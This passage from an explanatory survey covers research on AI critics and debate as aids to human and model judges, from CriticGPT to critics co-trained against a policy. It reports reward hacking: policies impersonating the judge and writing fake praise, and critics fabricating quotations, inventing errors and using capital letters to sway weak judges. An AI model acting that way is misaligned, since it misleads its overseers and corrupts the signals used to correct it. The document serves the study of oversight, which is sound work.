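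Some of the summaries resembled a dishonest consultant's case, because their human writers had planted a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help, still less than half. The writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so false alarms did not become noticeably more common.

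In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code, using RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews programs written by ChatGPT. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model critiques to those by human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic models also caught more of the bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted, although the human reviewers had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

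These critics invented more bugs and complained about more trivial matters than people did, and teams of a person and a critic fell in between. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both real and imaginary bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would be best for training.

CriticGPT was also tested on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The results still show that ordinary raters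 had approved answers with serious flaws, and that a critic could find some of them.

CriticGPT was itself in the position of a consultant. It was rewarded for critiques that people rated highly, but those people might not have been able to check its claims. McAleese and colleagues gave this difficulty as one reason for inserting bugs by hand. A contractor who had planted a bug knew whether the critique had found it, much as an experimenter in a consultancy study knows the right answer. Knowing about the planted bug helped less in judging whether the critique's other complaints were true.

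Neither study trained a policy with the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better policy, because testing this would have been expensive. They acknowledged that the assumption could fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of its own. A policy could learn to exploit these, as it could exploit errors that all raters share.

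### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weaker model, acting as judge, assigns rewards more accurately with a critic than under open consultancy. On their coding problems and logic puzzles, the same stronger model played both the proposer, which wrote and defended a solution, and the critic, which was free to agree with it.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by *macro-F1*, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Let $R$ be the number of right answers the judge accepts, $W$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, and $E$ the number of mistaken verdicts. Then

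$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2R}{2R+E} + \frac{2W}{2W+E}\right)$$

If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never recognises a wrong answer. A judge that accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has the same accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 therefore penalises a credulous judge, whose accuracy looks good when the expert is usually right.

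The table gives the results in percentage points. The gain is the difference between a full debate and open consultancy. The last two columns compare a judge who saw one opening critique with a judge who saw only the solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
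| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. When the judge was given simpler instructions, it did better in consultancy and the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more robust estimate. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

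Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower under debate than under consultancy, while they rejected right answers about as often under both. The Opus pairing is a partial exception. Its judge rejected too many right answers when it saw only the solution, and the opening critique mainly led it to accept more of them.

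The last two columns are changes in $a$ and $b$, the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. One critique raised $a-b$ by 37, 33 and 25 points in the first three pairings, and changed it by −4 and +4 in the other two. The first three increases would give a policy trained on these verdicts a much stronger incentive to be right, though the right and wrong answers again came from different questions.

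Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges who also read the later speeches gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not reliably help. On code, having two consultants each defend their own solution barely changed the stronger judge's performance and lowered the weaker judge's by 5.6 points. The judge needed a comment on the solution it was judging, not just more text.

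Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why only some pairings succeeded. The first is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the unsuccessful pairings, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it had done so 78–100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the small Qwen judge's rate also fell. Both judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it, so a critic can reduce the checking it is supposed to prompt.

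The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge of the same size, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

A critic's contribution is also limited. In the successful pairings, judges' accuracy ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, and the critic erred mostly by agreeing with wrong solutions. If the model that missed clause 31 as a proposer also misses it as a critic, the judge gets the same mistake from both.

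### How a critic changes the policy's incentive

A critic that improves individual verdicts may also make bluffing less profitable. Suppose the critic talks the judge out of a share $f$ of the wrong answers it would have accepted, and a share $g$ of the right ones. The incentive to be right changes from $a-b$ to

$$a(1-g) - b(1-f)$$

This is an improvement only if $f/g > a/b$. With the rough values from the human consultancies, $a = 0.88$ and $b = 0.40$, the critic has to remove accepted wrong answers at more than 2.2 times the rate at which it removes accepted right ones. A critic that removes half of the accepted wrong answers and a tenth of the accepted right ones raises the incentive from 0.48 to 0.59. If it removes a quarter of the right ones instead, the incentive falls to 0.46. False alarms therefore lower the reward for being right, as well as inconveniencing the rater.

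The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but it will change during training. Suppose a critic is good at spotting invented quotations but poor at spotting omitted exceptions. The policy will gradually stop inventing quotations and start omitting exceptions, so $f$ will fall even though the critic hasn't changed. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together are one fixed source of reward. They may be much harder to fool than the judge alone, but the policy still has unlimited attempts.

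If a critic trains alongside the policy and is rewarded whenever the policy fails to convince the judge, it should get better at attacking whatever the policy currently does. Debate is supposed to create this pressure, which consultancy lacks. But the same reward reinforces false objections that the judge believes.

### A critic that trains against the policy

Kenton and colleagues gave the policy an opponent in the 2026 mathematics experiment described earlier, in which a policy trained alone learned to exploit a weaker, frozen judge. In the debate arm, the policy wrote a solution, a critic replied with a short critique, and the judge read both and gave eight verdicts. The policy's reward was the share $r$ of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$, so six favourable verdicts out of eight gave the policy 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles under different instructions,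 and neither role could read the other's private reasoning.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between judging without help and knowing the answers. The improvement is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they counted several solutions to the same problem as independent.

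After the peak, accuracy stayed close to its maximum instead of collapsing, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. This matters more than the extra 2 points to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. For the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so after the same number of steps the debating policy had less practice at persuading the judge. Slower training is a weaker explanation for the higher peak. Both roles also seem to have stopped improving well before the runs ended, which suggests that training had roughly settled.

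The policy also stopped impersonating the judge and writing praise from an imaginary opponent, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims in the solution, and these points convinced the judge. The critic also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but this rarely won a majority of the verdicts.

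The critic's reward shaped its behaviour more than its instructions did. One version of the instructions was to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another was to make the strongest case against every solution, but both led to the same combative behaviour. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

Two further tests suggest why accuracy stopped short of 77.3%. The researchers froze the solutions and trained only the critic, now using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the model could often detect that a solution was wrong without being able to convince the judge. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2022, when even their largest models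 seemed to detect flaws that they did not put into words.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The result depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because longer critiques swayed the judge. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of training with debate.

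If the critic wins almost every time, the judge goes from believing every answer to believing almost none. Then $a$ and $b$ are both close to zero, and the policy has little to gain by being right. The fifty-word limit leaves enough room to cite clause 31, but a mistake that runs through ten steps of a calculation may take much longer to explain.

Even with word limits, the critic could bluff the weakened judge described earlier. It fabricated quotations from the solution, claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis, which easily swayed the judge.

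The weakened judge did best when the policy could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The accuracy of the solutions followed the same order, and with the reply it nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with a critique alone. In these exchanges the policy also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

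The reply made no difference with the standard judge, and later speeches made no difference in the study by Elasky and colleagues. A plausible reason is that a reply mainly helps against false objections. The critic in that study was not rewarded for winning and seldom invented errors, so there was little to rebut.

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a policy and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The policy's solutions also became more accurate in that work, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse.

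A critic can make the judge less accurate while training still favours right answers. Suppose its baseless attacks halve the judge's acceptance rate for every kind of answer, from $a = 0.88$ and $b = 0.40$ to 0.44 and 0.20. If half of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 74% to 62%, but a right answer is still more than twice as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The incentive, $a - b$, halves to 0.24, which in the exact solution given earlier has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

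One test by Kenton and colleagues fits this. They told both the policy and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The policy learned to ignore the instruction, but the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate. The policy still reached about the same peak accuracy. A developer who only wants accurate answers might accept this, because the critic is no longer needed after training. But if one model plays both roles, that model has also spent much of its training learning to make persuasive false accusations.

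The two teams' results differ in how much worse the judge did, and Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the problems and the models. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, had largely mastered before training. Critiques could therefore do little to help the judge, and Wells and colleagues had to handicap the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models.

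Easy problems would also encourage the critic to bluff. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 5% of the time, while one that attacks everything can win whenever the judge is gullible. If only 60% are right, there are many more real errors to find. But the word limits may matter as much as the difficulty, because the critic in the harder experiment also exploited the judge until the researchers limited how much it could write.

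### Whether the critic has to learn

If a critic works as an opponent, one that adapts to the policy should do better than one that doesn't. The evidence conflicts. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as frozen critics and got results similar to or worse than with no critic. They conclude that training the critic alongside the policy is essential, but they give no figures for these runs.

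Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 without training any model. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller model judged every combination. The researchers could then imitate training by selection. Write $J(s,c)$ for the judge's estimate that solution $s$ is correct after reading critique $c$. In the idealised limit, the procedure chooses

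$$\arg\max_{s}\,\min_{c}\; J(s,c)$$

which is the solution that best survives its most damaging critique. This resembles the condition from the theory of debate that a claim must stand up to every possible reply, except that here only 50 replies are available. In practice, the researchers varied how hard they selected on each side, taking the best of up to 20 solutions and the most damaging of up to 10 critiques.

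Without a critic, choosing the solutions that a weak judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on grid puzzles. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs, where it counteracted overfitting to the judge. But using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference.

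A follow-up analysis posted in the comments suggests why. A judge's estimate varies with the critique it reads, and averaging over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal by making the estimate steadier. Using the same critiques to find the harshest one helped little, except on programming problems where the policy could reply. On this evidence, the critic worked more like a panel of reviewers than an opponent.

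Arcadia Alignment considers the question unsettled because selecting the harshest critique also made the estimates noisier, which could have hidden a small benefit. Results varied by programming problem. Selection helped when the critic was barely able to find an input that made the program fail, and hurt on a problem where even the best critique contained no such input.

In one example, a critique convinced the judge despite containing an error. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and it used a wrong formula. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique that found no counterexample, and a zero chance after a stronger critique. The stronger critique gave a real counterexample, a network with two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6. But it gave the true answer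 as 4, when it is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of one arm and then four more on average to reach the end of the other.

The right of reply had mixed effects here as well, raising accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowering it on formal proofs. The researchers also tried giving the policy as many extra thinking tokens as a debate would have used. This worked less well than the critic and the reply on the first two tasks but better on proofs.

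The disagreement over frozen critics may come from differences in the strength of optimisation. Taking the best of 20 solutions can make any kind of answer at most 20 times as common. A trick that appears in one answer out of a thousand can therefore appear in at most 2% of the selected answers, however well it works on the judge and the critic. Training has no such limit, and it can also teach the policy to reuse a trick on other questions. An ordinary critic may be enough while the policy is choosing among its usual answers, but fail once training has found an answer that the critic can't fault. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that an optimised critic may become useful only after the policy has started to exploit the ordinary one.

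The critics differed too. The frozen critic in the selection experiment was as capable as the policy, because the same model played both roles, and it was instructed not to concede. In a long training run, a frozen critic may start out as capable as the policy but fall behind as the policy improves. The study by Elasky and colleagues suggests that a critic with no advantage over the judge contributes nothing. A critic that no longer understands the policy's mistakes could lose its advantage on the answers where the judge needs it.

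Training the critic doesn't make it fully independent. In the mathematics experiment, it shared all its parameters with the policy, so a fact missing from one was probably missing from the other. The critic did have a different task, and a model that misses clause 31 when answering the tenant may find it when rewarded for looking for exceptions. If the model can't identify clause 31 as an exception, opposed rewards won't help.

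These studies have not yet combined human raters with policy training. Human raters found more flaws with a critic's help, but the researchers trained no policy on their ratings. The co-trained critic kept accuracy from collapsing, but its judge was a model and its task was competition mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect difficulty on questions with no clear right answer, and that difficulty would apply to the critic's arguments as well as the policy's.

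The critics in these studies fall into three groups:

| Critic | What it is rewarded for | Independence from the policy | Right of reply to the critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper for a rater or judge | Nothing, or critiques that people rate highly | Often the same model or a close relative | Usually none; later speeches added little for model judges | More flaws found, with some false alarms; model judges gained only if the critic was better than they were and they checked its claims |
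| Frozen critic during optimisation | Nothing | Does not change with the policy, but may share its blind spots | Helped on code and puzzles, hurt on formal proofs | No better than no critic in preliminary training runs; reduced overfitting to the judge when researchers only selected among sampled answers |
| Co-trained opponent | $1-r$ when the policy earns $r$ | Opposed reward, but the same parameters in the mathematics experiment | Helped when the judge was weak | Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and held; without word limits, the critic exploited the judge |
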